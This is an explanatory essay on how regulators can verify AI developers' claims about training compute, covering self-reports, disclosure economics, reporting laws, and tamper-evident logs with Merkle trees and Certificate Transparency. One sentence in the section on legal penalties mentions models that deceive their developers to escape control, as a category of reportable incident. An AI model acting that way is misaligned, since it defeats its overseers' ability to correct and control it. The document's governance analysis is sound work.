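# How far a verifier must trust the party it checks: self-reports, signed logs, audits and independent instruments

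## What does a verifier have to take on trust?

Verification means finding out whether a party's claim about its own conduct is true. Tax inspectors check a company's books, nuclear inspectors check a state's uranium stock, and environmental agencies check the smoke from a chimney. The prover is the party that makes the claim and controls the thing the claim is about, and the verifier is the party that wants to know whether the claim is true. Harack, Trager and colleagues use these terms in *Verification for International AI Governance* for states that check each other's compliance with agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), and note that some agreements require a state to take both roles at once.

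Two states may pass up an agreement they both want if neither can tell whether the other is keeping it. Harack and colleagues give the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible partly because negotiators had new ways of verifying missiles. AI developers have a similar problem. They publish principles and make commitments, but outsiders mostly lack the means to tell whether the companies act on them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a long multi-author study, starts from this problem and examines how developers could make their claims checkable.

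In that study, a claim is verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and argument can make it more or less likely. "We trained this model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations" meets this definition, but "Our models are safe" does not. Evidence is anything that changes how likely a claim is, and outside mathematics it seldom provides certainty.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* uses "trust" to mean the confidence that one party gains in another's claims because of evidence. But evidence always depends on trust assumptions, which are conditions that the verifier cannot check itself and that must hold for the evidence to support its conclusion. Suppose an agency reads a sulphur meter in a factory's chimney and concludes that the factory keeps within its limit. The reading supports that conclusion only if the factory has no second chimney. A verifier can find such assumptions by supposing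 that the claim is false and asking what would have to be happening for the evidence to look exactly as it does.

### A month of computing on 10,000 chips

Take a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that over the month they deliver 40% of the peak. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, and the month's total is

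10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

A declaration is a prover's own statement of what it has or did, which the verifier compares with other evidence. The developer that runs the site declares that half of the computing went into one training run and half into answering customers' requests with finished models. By this account, the training run took about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

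The split matters because a model's training computation has legal consequences in Europe. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore carries systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation passes 10²⁵ operations. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept this threshold. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it takes on further duties, including adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one.

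If the second half of the month was also training for the same model, the run used all 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations and crossed the line by less than 4%. A small error about utilisation could therefore change the result. Had the chips averaged 38% of their peak instead of 40%, even a full month of training would have stayed below the line. The claim about customers can be much less accurate without changing the result, because about 93% of the computing declared as serving would have to have been training for the run to cross the line. If the figure for the total is right, a verifier that could establish that even a tenth of the declared serving was real could rule out a crossing on this month's computing at this site.

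The qualification about this month and this site is serious because the Act counts cumulative computation. If a training run started in the spring or continued in another building, its earlier operations still count toward the total.

### Five steps from the event to the conclusion

A fact about those chips reaches the verifier in five steps. The first step is the event, a training job that the chips carry out. A measurement turns the event into a number, perhaps through a counter on the chip, the job-scheduling software, or an electricity meter. A person or program stores the number in a record, and the developer uses the record to write a report. Finally, someone interprets what the report means for the claim. Whoever controls a step can distort the fact there, and the distortion remains in the later steps.

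A prover that knows what the verifier will measure can cheat by arranging the event itself. This is the least obvious place to cheat, because the event seems to come before any evidence exists. The prover can move the training to a site that nobody watches, or write the training job so that it resembles customer traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states might check one another's large-scale computing, lists a version of this among its unsolved problems: how to detect code and data that a prover has designed to fool a check that re-runs parts of its program.

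A developer can report a wrong figure without lying. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers estimate their own training computation from either hardware use or model architecture. They must keep records of the method and stay within a 30% margin of error, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If the month in question was spent entirely on training, an estimate of 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations would be within 30% of the true figure and well under the threshold.

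Someone can tamper with the record after the month ends by deleting training jobs or relabeling them as serving. Cheating in the report is even easier, because the developer doesn't have to alter the record. It can leave a job out of the summary, or choose a reporting period that splits a long training run in two. The verifier sees only the report unless it can check the earlier steps. The Future Society and other groups raise this concern in an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They worry that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for instance, computing use.

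The prover often influences the verifier's interpretation of the evidence. The Act counts computation used for a model's training, for example, and someone has to decide whether to include abandoned runs. Martino Lena's opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that the Commission's AI Office enforces rules whose key terms developers still partly define themselves, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Part of its remedy is disclosure of those choices, but its point about control is sound. A verifier with perfect access to the first four steps can still reach the prover's preferred conclusion if the prover supplies the definitions. Access also cannot show whether the rule measures the right thing. Baker and colleagues stress that a verifier may establish beyond doubt that a model used fewer than some number of operations and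 still need a separate analysis of whether that number is related to the danger.

A safeguard at one step does not protect the steps before it. If the developer signs its log every night, the signature lets a verifier detect later changes to the log, but not readings that were already false when it was signed.

### Honesty, competence and equipment

Whether a verifier can trust a developer involves separate questions about honesty, competence and equipment, which have different answers. A dishonest developer might deliberately label a training job as serving. A large site runs thousands of jobs, and an engineer acting in good faith may file a training experiment under the customer product it was meant to improve. Even when the people in charge are honest and capable, a counter can miss operations and a meter can drift.

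The distinction matters because a remedy for one source of error may not work on another. Fines and whistleblower protection work against dishonesty but do little for a drifting meter, which needs calibration or a second meter of a different make. Standard methods and a second reviewer help with honest mistakes, but a determined liar can follow the standard method with false inputs. A verifier that is satisfied that the developer is honest still has to check for faulty instruments and honest mistakes.

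The same questions apply to everyone else the verifier relies on. An honest auditor may lack the expertise for the job. A chip maker may be competent but answerable to a rival government, and Baker and colleagues call untrusted suppliers a severe problem for any scheme built on the chips' own security features.

### What the declaration leaves out, and how a check can err

A declaration can be incorrect, because something the prover declared is false, or incomplete, because the prover left out something it should have declared. Baker and colleagues divide their whole problem this way. To check declared computing, a verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and that the models have the required properties. To check for undeclared computing, it has to account for all use of known data centres, and then satisfy itself that nobody has hidden data centres or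 large scattered collections of chips.

Completeness is usually harder to check than correctness. A verifier can check a listed item by inspecting it, but it has no such starting point for finding items left off the list. Inspecting ten thousand chips could not establish that the list is complete, but finding one hidden cluster would disprove it. Harack and colleagues count this uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

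In the running example, the two failures overlap. If the "serving" half was really training, the developer's statement about serving is incorrect and its statement about training is incomplete. A verifier could catch this by showing that the customer traffic was too small to use so much computing, or by finding traces of more training than the developer declared. An undeclared second site would be a failure of completeness alone, and everything at the first site could look normal.

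A check can also err in two ways, by missing a violation that happened or by raising a false alarm when none did. The verifier can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose it knows that developers' estimates may be 30% off and investigates every declared training run above 7 × 10²⁴ operations. It then catches any run that reached 10²⁵ but was underestimated within that margin. It also investigates an honest developer that used 8 × 10²⁴ and reported exactly that. It still misses the declaration in the example, at 5.2 × 10²⁴, because mislabelling half a month creates an error far larger than the margin. How many false alarms are worth accepting for a given chance of detection depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

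### The arrangements side by side

In a self-report, the first row of the table, the prover does all the measuring and recording. Each of the other arrangements takes some of the five steps away from the prover, or limits what the prover can do in them without being noticed.

| Arrangement | Who controls the measurement | Who controls the record | What the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
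| Self-report | Prover | Prover | The prover's honesty, competence and equipment at every step, and the completeness of the report |
| Tamper-evident log (a record in which later alteration or deletion shows) | Prover | Prover, but it cannot rewrite old entries unnoticed once the verifier holds a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data | That the entries were true when the prover wrote them, and that every job left an entry |
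| Third-party audit | Mostly the prover; the auditor for tests it runs itself | Prover for the source material, auditor for its own findings | The auditor's independence and skill, and that the access it had was enough for its stated level of assurance |
| Re-execution (running a sample of the declared computation again) | Prover for the original run; verifier, or a machine both sides accept, for the repeat | Prover, which supplies code, data and intermediate results | That the prover could not predict or spoof the sample, and that it ran nothing else |
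| Zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond its truth) | Nobody measures; the proof covers the calculation itself | Prover, bound by its commitments | The cryptography and the software, that the proven statement is the relevant one, and that the prover ran nothing else |
| Hardware attestation (a chip's signed statement about the software it is running) | The chip, in the prover's building and to its maker's design | The chip signs; the prover usually stores | The maker, its secret keys, the chip's resistance to tampering, and that no chips sit outside the scheme |
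| Verifier-installed instrument, such as a power meter or a network tap (a device that copies the data passing along a cable) | Verifier | Verifier, or both sides jointly | That nobody has interfered with the device, that it covers every relevant cable, and that the signal means what the verifier thinks |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff who saw the event | Whoever receives their accounts | That someone who knows will talk, and will talk truthfully |
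| National intelligence | Verifier | Verifier | Its own sources and analysts; other states must trust the verifier too |

A later row is not always better than an earlier one. A verifier that distrusts the chip's maker gets little from attestation and may do better with a good auditor and generous access. A verifier can believe the reading from a meter it bought, sealed and installed, but that reading only measures electricity, while the claim being checked is about training. Baker and colleagues expect that provers could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation. However, the results of those programmes and interviews depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

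In practice, verifiers combine these arrangements. Harack and colleagues recommend this because every tool has weaknesses that another may cover. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully built, though these systems mostly do not exist yet. The independence of the layers matters as much as their number, because two checks that draw on the same log will both fail if the log is false.

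For the 10,000 chips, re-running a sample of the declared training run can support the first half of the declaration but not the second. A power meter can set an upper limit on the month's total, but the developer still supplies the labels that divide it. With a tamper-evident log, the developer has to commit to those labels before learning which jobs the verifier will pick.

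## What does a self-reported claim establish?

The developer in the running example declares that half of its computing for the month went to training and half to serving customers. An outsider who has only this declaration depends on the developer at every step, from running the chips to wording the declaration. The declaration is still useful, mostly for reasons that don't require believing it.

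Someone may later prove a self-reported claim false, for instance by showing that sales were very low in a month when a company declared they were high. The claim also makes someone answerable for it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* links accountability to testability, since outsiders can hold a developer to account only for a claim precise enough to test. Other checks can also be compared with the claim. An inspector who finds 7,000 chips training on a Tuesday has learned little if the developer never said how many there should be. If the developer had declared 5,000 for that day, it would have to explain the discrepancy.

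When a developer files a declaration, it makes the claim more likely to be true only if the developer would probably have said something else if the claim were false. Economists have identified two situations in which this condition holds.

### When words alone inform

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose interests differ. The receiver hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects them both. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own. In every equilibrium of this model, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. The message has to be vague because the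 sender would shade exact figures in its own favour if the receiver took them at face value.

Suppose a model's risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants its strictness to equal the risk. The developer also wants a response that grows with the risk, but always 0.1 milder than the regulator would choose. It can say "low" or "high", and it switches from one to the other at some cutoff c. On hearing "low", the regulator picks the middle of the lower interval, c/2. On hearing "high", it picks (1 + c)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly c must find the two responses equally bad, so its preferred strictness lies halfway between them:

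c − 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 0.7.

The regulator learns only whether the risk is above 0.7. With this much disagreement, the developer could not credibly report anything more precise. If the developer wanted a response 0.25 milder than the one the regulator prefers, the cutoff would reach 1 and the regulator would learn nothing from the report.

Sobel and Crawford proved, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything if the parties' interests coincide, but the receiver might as well ignore the message if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

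AI developers and regulators share some interests. Neither wants a model that helps someone build a weapon, and a developer may volunteer a warning about one. Their interests diverge when the law imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer that only wants to avoid those duties will report that its model is below the threshold, whether or not it is. An honest developer whose model is below the threshold will report the same thing, so the regulator learns nothing from the claim.

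### Silence as bad news

In the other situation, the listener can check the claims. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a seller who may keep quiet but cannot lie ends up disclosing everything. Economists call this unravelling.

Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Any number on the label must be true, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. Suppose buyers at first treat an unlabelled box as average and pay for 50 apples. A seller with more than 50 then gains by labelling the box. The boxes still without labels now hold 25 on average, so a seller with more than 25 apples also gains by labelling, and so on until buyers take a missing label to mean an empty box. The same reasoning applies to vague labels. Buyers take "at least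 six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven.

Milgrom's model also covers a regulated firm that chooses which data to show its regulator. The regulator's best policy is extreme scepticism, which means assuming that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable. If this worked for AI, regulators would need few disclosure rules, because developers with good safety results would publish them and everyone would infer that the others' results were bad.

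The assumptions mostly don't hold for AI developers. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two of them: the market knows that the manager has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. The first fails if, for example, half of all apple sellers never counted their apples. Buyers then can't tell whether a seller who says nothing is hiding a low count or doesn't know the count, and the price of an unlabelled box settles at about 41 apples. At that price, the unlabelled boxes are a mixture of uncounted ones, which hold 50 apples on average, and counted ones with fewer than 41, which hold about 21 on average. There are roughly twelve uncounted boxes for every five counted ones, so the overall average is about 41. A seller who knows that a box holds 5 apples therefore keeps quiet and is paid for 41. Outsiders are in the same position as these buyers whenever they don't know which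 tests an AI company has run.

Disclosure can also do harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for independent audits of the leading AI companies, partly because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. A company that won't describe a safeguard may be trying to conceal a weakness from its regulator or to keep attackers from learning how the safeguard works.

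The claims also have to be checkable. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which patients cannot easily verify because "best" is too vague. "Our safeguards are robust" is vague in the same way. Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but a report alone cannot show that it is complete. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information about AI systems rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

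Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller then shows the most favourable items, and a sceptical buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Someone who reads ten benchmark scores can correct for this selection only if they know that the developer ran a hundred benchmarks.

People are often less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers overestimated how favourable the withheld information was. A regulator that seldom finds out whether its past judgements were right has little chance to learn to be more sceptical.

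Grossman's partial answer for qualities that nobody can check directly is for the seller to guarantee a result that the buyer can observe. A car buyer cannot inspect the workmanship but will notice a breakdown, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers can treat a refusal to offer one as a bad sign. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified kinds of incident, though this would help only with incidents that come to light.

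### Methane: the reports against the air

The official figure for methane emissions from the American oil and gas industry shows how inaccurate a reporting system can be. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates it by adding up emissions component by component. The figure is a government estimate that draws on industry data, so an error in it does not prove that any company lied.

Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, estimated the same emissions from measurements of whole facilities. They relied mainly on downwind readings, taken with little or no warning to the operator, and scaled them up to the whole country. They compared their method with aircraft measurements in nine production areas and found no statistically significant difference. Their total for 2015 was 13 million tonnes of methane,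 about 60% higher than the EPA's 8.1 million. Uncertainty could not explain the gap, because the low end of their range was well above the high end of the EPA's.

When Alvarez and colleagues rebuilt a component inventory with recent measurements, its figure for production sites came within about 10% of the EPA's, so outdated numbers were not the main problem. They concluded that the inventory misses emissions from malfunctions. An aerial infrared survey of about 8,000 production sites had found large plumes at about 4% of them, mostly from the hatches and vents of storage tanks. A report can describe working equipment correctly and still leave out much of what escapes when equipment fails. Alvarez and colleagues also thought it plausible that operators with cleaner sites were more willing to let measurement teams in, and that workers took more care when a team was due, but they found the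 size of this bias very hard to determine.

Later surveys found larger gaps, though not everywhere. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) covered six regions with 52% of onshore oil production and 29% of gas production. Emissions averaged about three times the government's estimates, according to Axios' *Methane emissions are triple government estimates* (2024), and fewer than 2% of well sites produced most of the emissions from wells. But in the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado, the survey's estimates matched the EPA's or fell below them, according to Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher*. The Los Angeles Times' *US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds* (2024) reported that the team had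 no night-time measurements and did not calculate a national average.

The Environmental Defense Fund's *New data show US oil gas methane emissions over four times higher* reports an even larger gap, based on flights over areas with 70% of onshore production. The Fund is an advocacy group, and some of its staff worked on the 2018 study, so its result is not a fully independent confirmation. Together, the surveys are good evidence of a large overall underestimate, but they do not give regulators a single factor for correcting any one region's figures.

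### AI reports that mislead without a lie

A developer can choose the conditions of a test. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles on standard software and 95% on software its developer built for the purpose. Both scores are true, but a developer that publishes only the higher one leads readers to overestimate how well the model does in other set-ups. A verifier should therefore ask which set-up was used and how many the developer tried.

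A developer can also act as its own judge. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. For example, a company might have its own model estimate each month what share of the company's research AI carried out. If the model overestimates the share by a constant amount, the reported level is too high but any rise is real. If the error changes from month to month, a reported rise may not be real either. The company could reduce this uncertainty by letting outsiders assess a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's estimates.

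Even an accurate report can come late. If a company discovers in August an incident that happened in June, and tells the government in September, there is one delay before discovery and another before the report. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second, and shortening the first takes better monitoring. Reports also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit finding may mislead within days or weeks. A developer's own findings stay accurate no longer than an auditor's.

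### What the law requires, and what a false report costs

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economic theory paper, places cheap talk and verifiable disclosure at opposite ends of a continuum. A penalty for false statements moves a developer's report away from the cheap-talk end. California's SB 53 has imposed such penalties since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act provides for fines, and developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to meet their duties under the Act.

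| Rules | What large developers report | Deadline for serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A public safety framework, a public report on each new frontier model, and summaries of risks from internal use for the state | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | A public safety framework, and incidents to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
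| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | A safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, both to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or concludes that one occurred. A company with weak monitoring can therefore report months after the event and still be on time. The definitions also limit which incidents must be reported. California's list of critical incidents consists mostly of deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control, so a leak of customers' data would not obviously qualify.

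SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects honest mistakes, but it also means that a regulator who finds a wrong figure has to show that the developer had no reasonable basis for it. A developer that fears a fine for a false statement can also protect itself by writing a vague one, unless the law specifies exactly what it must state.

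The fines are modest for the companies they apply to. California's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. A fine also deters only in proportion to the chance of having to pay it. If one false report in twenty is discovered, the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $50,000. The European maximum is much higher for a large company, but the Commission also needs evidence from outside the report, perhaps from an auditor or a whistleblower, to show that the report was false.

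### The declaration for the 10,000 chips

The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the data centre's whole output for the month. Neither law would require a report on the model unless earlier computing had brought it up to that level. Under the EU AI Act, the developer must document the model's training computation and give the figure to the AI Office on request. That covers the training half of the declaration, but the Act does not require a matching account of how the data centre spent the rest of its time.

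The developer's statement that the run took 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations establishes almost nothing, because a developer that had crossed the threshold would have the same reason to make it. The statement about serving customers is more useful because, if true, it has consequences outside the company. A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text) it reads or writes. If the developer's model has 100 billion parameters, 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations correspond to about 26 trillion tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, customers would have paid about $26 million.

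A regulator could compare that figure with invoices and ask customers to confirm them. Confirming even a tenth of the declared serving would rule out a crossing on this month's computing at this site, so $2.6 million of genuine sales might be enough. But this calculation depends on the model size the developer reported. If the model actually has 10 billion parameters, each token needs a tenth as much computing, and the same invoices account for only 1% of the declared serving.

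The regulator could also adopt Milgrom's scepticism as a rule and count all computing at the site as training unless the developer shows otherwise. A developer with real customers could then lower its assessed total by producing evidence of them. The rule would disadvantage an honest developer whose contracts forbid it to name its customers, and it would not cover computing that the declaration leaves out, such as computing at a second site or in earlier months. It also would not stop the developer from waiting until the month ends to see how close the total came to the threshold before deciding which jobs to call training.

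## What do signatures and tamper-evident logs add?

A regulator can stop a developer from waiting until the end of the month to label its jobs by requiring it to commit to a record of the labels every night. The developer can send a 32-byte cryptographic hash of the record instead of the record itself, which may run to millions of entries and contain trade secrets.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Suppose the developer gives the regulator the hash of Monday's job list on Monday night and produces the list itself three months later. The regulator hashes the list and compares the result with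 the hash it received on Monday. If they match, this is the list that existed on Monday. The hash is therefore a commitment, which means the developer can't later change the list unnoticed, even though the regulator hasn't seen it yet.

The regulator could guess a short entry from its hash. If an entry can only read "job 17: training" or "job 17: serving", the regulator can hash both versions and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it and reveals the number only with the entry.

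A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign, the signer's software hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only someone with the private key can produce it. A regulator that holds a signed hash can later prove that the hash came from the developer. This proof depends on the private key staying secret. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, a student project report, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) notes that chips that sign statements about their own software also depend on secret keys, and that anyone who extracts a chip's key can forge its statements.

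Signatures do little to stop the signer from changing a record. The developer can rewrite Monday's list in October and sign it again, and the new signature will be as valid as the old one. The regulator notices the change only because it already holds the hash from Monday.

### From a chain to a tree

A hash chain links the entries of a log. If Xₙ is the newest entry and H is the hash function, each new commitment is

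Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁, Xₙ).

Every commitment contains the one before it, so the latest one fixes the whole history. Changing entry 5 would change C₅ and every later commitment. But to check entry 5 against the latest commitment, a regulator has to recompute every step in between.

A Merkle tree avoids most of this work by combining hashes in pairs. Take a log with eight entries and hash each one. Then hash the eight results in pairs to get four, hash those in pairs to get two, and hash the last two to get a single root, which the developer sends to the regulator. To show later that entry 3 is in the log, the developer provides the entry and three hashes: that of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The regulator then works upwards:

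1. It hashes entry 3.
2. It combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
3. It combines that result with the hash for entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
4. It combines this with the hash for entries 5 to 8 and compares the outcome with the root it already holds.

A false entry 3 would lead to a different root. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 10 hashes are enough for 1,024 entries and 20 are enough for 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, which is enough to prove that an entry is in a log of about a million. The regulator learns nothing about the other entries except some hashes.

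Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a tree of this kind for cases where nobody trusts the log keeper. In a log of 80 million events, proving that a given event was present took about 3 kilobytes of data, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

The tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose the regulator received a root when the log held only four entries. That root is the combined hash of entries 1 to 4, which is still part of the larger tree. The developer sends the hash for entries 5 to 8, and the regulator combines it with the old root. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and everything new comes after them. The proof is a little longer when the old log's size isn't a power of two. For a log of 2²⁰ entries, it needs at most 21 hashes, according to the formula in *Certificate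 Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling.

A dishonest log keeper can still maintain two logs. A developer might show one to the European Commission and another to California. Both logs would grow properly and pass every proof check, so neither regulator could detect the deception alone. If they compared the roots they had received for the same night, they would see that the roots differed, and the developer's signatures on both would make the deception hard to deny. Crosby and Wallach therefore want readers to pass commitments on to one another, or the log keeper to publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Their scheme also depends on at least one incorruptible reader checking the log.

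### What happened with website certificates

Browsers use such logs to monitor certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites. When someone visits google.com, the site presents a certificate, which is a statement, signed by one of these authorities, that a certain public key belongs to google.com. A browser accepts a certificate for any site from any authority it trusts, so one careless or compromised authority can endanger every site.

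In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year, according to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government. The intruder entered the network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. On 28 August someone published a false certificate for Google's sites that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

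The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder controlled the servers where DigiNotar kept most of its logs, and had tampered with the logs. Investigators could use suspicious entries as clues, but could not treat a lack of them as evidence that no other false certificates existed. Since nobody could confidently tell the genuine certificates from the false ones, industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate that the affected parts of its business had issued.

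A Merkle tree whose roots went to outsiders would have exposed the deletion of old entries, but not a certificate that the intruder issued without logging it. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that followed, addresses this gap by having most browsers reject unlogged certificates. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp that commits it to including the certificate within a set time, and the browser checks for these timestamps when it connects. Many browsers require them from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). According to the blog post *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, 16 authorities mishandled changes to the logging system and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected.

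The logs have exposed errors that an authority's own checks missed. On 14 September 2015 Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested, and Google found it in the logs (Somogyi and Eijdenberg 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google then found several more in a few minutes using only the logs (Sleevi 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After another audit Symantec announced 164 more, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google's browser required logging for only one class of certificate at the time, so Google told Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

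A public log is of little use if nobody checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's service for looking up websites, and all twelve appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it overlooked the ones for its own service until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its system raised no alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, and it received so many other alerts that it had not turned alerts on for all its domains. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had abused the certificates. It called the discovery lucky, because most programs that use this kind of service do not require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have left these out.

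Laurie and colleagues warn that users must also trust the logs' operators, because an operator can evade the checks by showing different versions of a log to different readers. Their specification does not cover how readers could compare what they have seen. Requiring timestamps from several logs helps, because a dishonest authority then needs more than one accomplice.

### Why a faithful record can still be false

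A tamper-evident log protects false entries as well as true ones. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant could log garbage, which their system would preserve.

Certificate Transparency can handle false entries because a site owner such as Google knows which certificates it requested. Nobody outside an AI company has similar knowledge of the jobs it logs. Certificate Transparency can also handle omissions because browsers reject unlogged certificates, whereas a model from an unlogged training job works as well as any other. The success of certificate logs is therefore weak evidence that a log of AI computing would work without further checks.

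The regulator has to challenge some of the entries, for example by asking for a job's code and data and re-running part of it. Challenges are much more effective if the developer has already committed to the whole log. A developer that learns in advance which twenty jobs the regulator will examine can prepare convincing files for those twenty and ignore the rest. If it has to commit first, it must prepare files for every false entry, since any of them could be challenged. Crosby and Wallach argue that every commitment in a log needs some chance of being audited, because a log keeper can freely falsify an entry that they know nobody will check. A developer that commits only to a label such as "serving" can invent the supporting files later, so each entry should also include hashes of the job's code, data and intermediate results.

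The developer must not be able to influence the choice either. If a formula picks the entries from the digits of the root, nobody has to trust the regulator to choose fairly, but the developer can manipulate the result. Suppose that half the entries are false and the formula picks twenty. The chance that all twenty are true is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. But before sending the root, the developer can change the random number in one entry, recompute the hashes above it and see which entries the formula would now pick. An ordinary computer can quickly do this a million times, and the developer can then send a root for which the formula picks only true entries. The regulator should draw the entries only after it has received the root, or both sides could agree to use the numbers of a public lottery held the next day.

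### A signed record of the month's jobs

Suppose the developer in the running example logs one entry for each chip and each hour, and sends the regulator a signed root every night. The month then has 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million entries, and the regulator can verify that any one of them is present using 23 hashes (736 bytes). The format requires an entry for every hour of every listed chip, so omitting a training job would leave a visible gap. To hide the job, the developer would have to label those hours falsely, and the regulator can challenge the label.

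Crosby and Wallach also describe how to attach flags to the tree so that a log keeper can prove it has returned every entry with a given flag. The regulator could ask for all the hours marked "training" and check that it had received every hour with that mark in the log, but the developer would still have decided which hours to mark.

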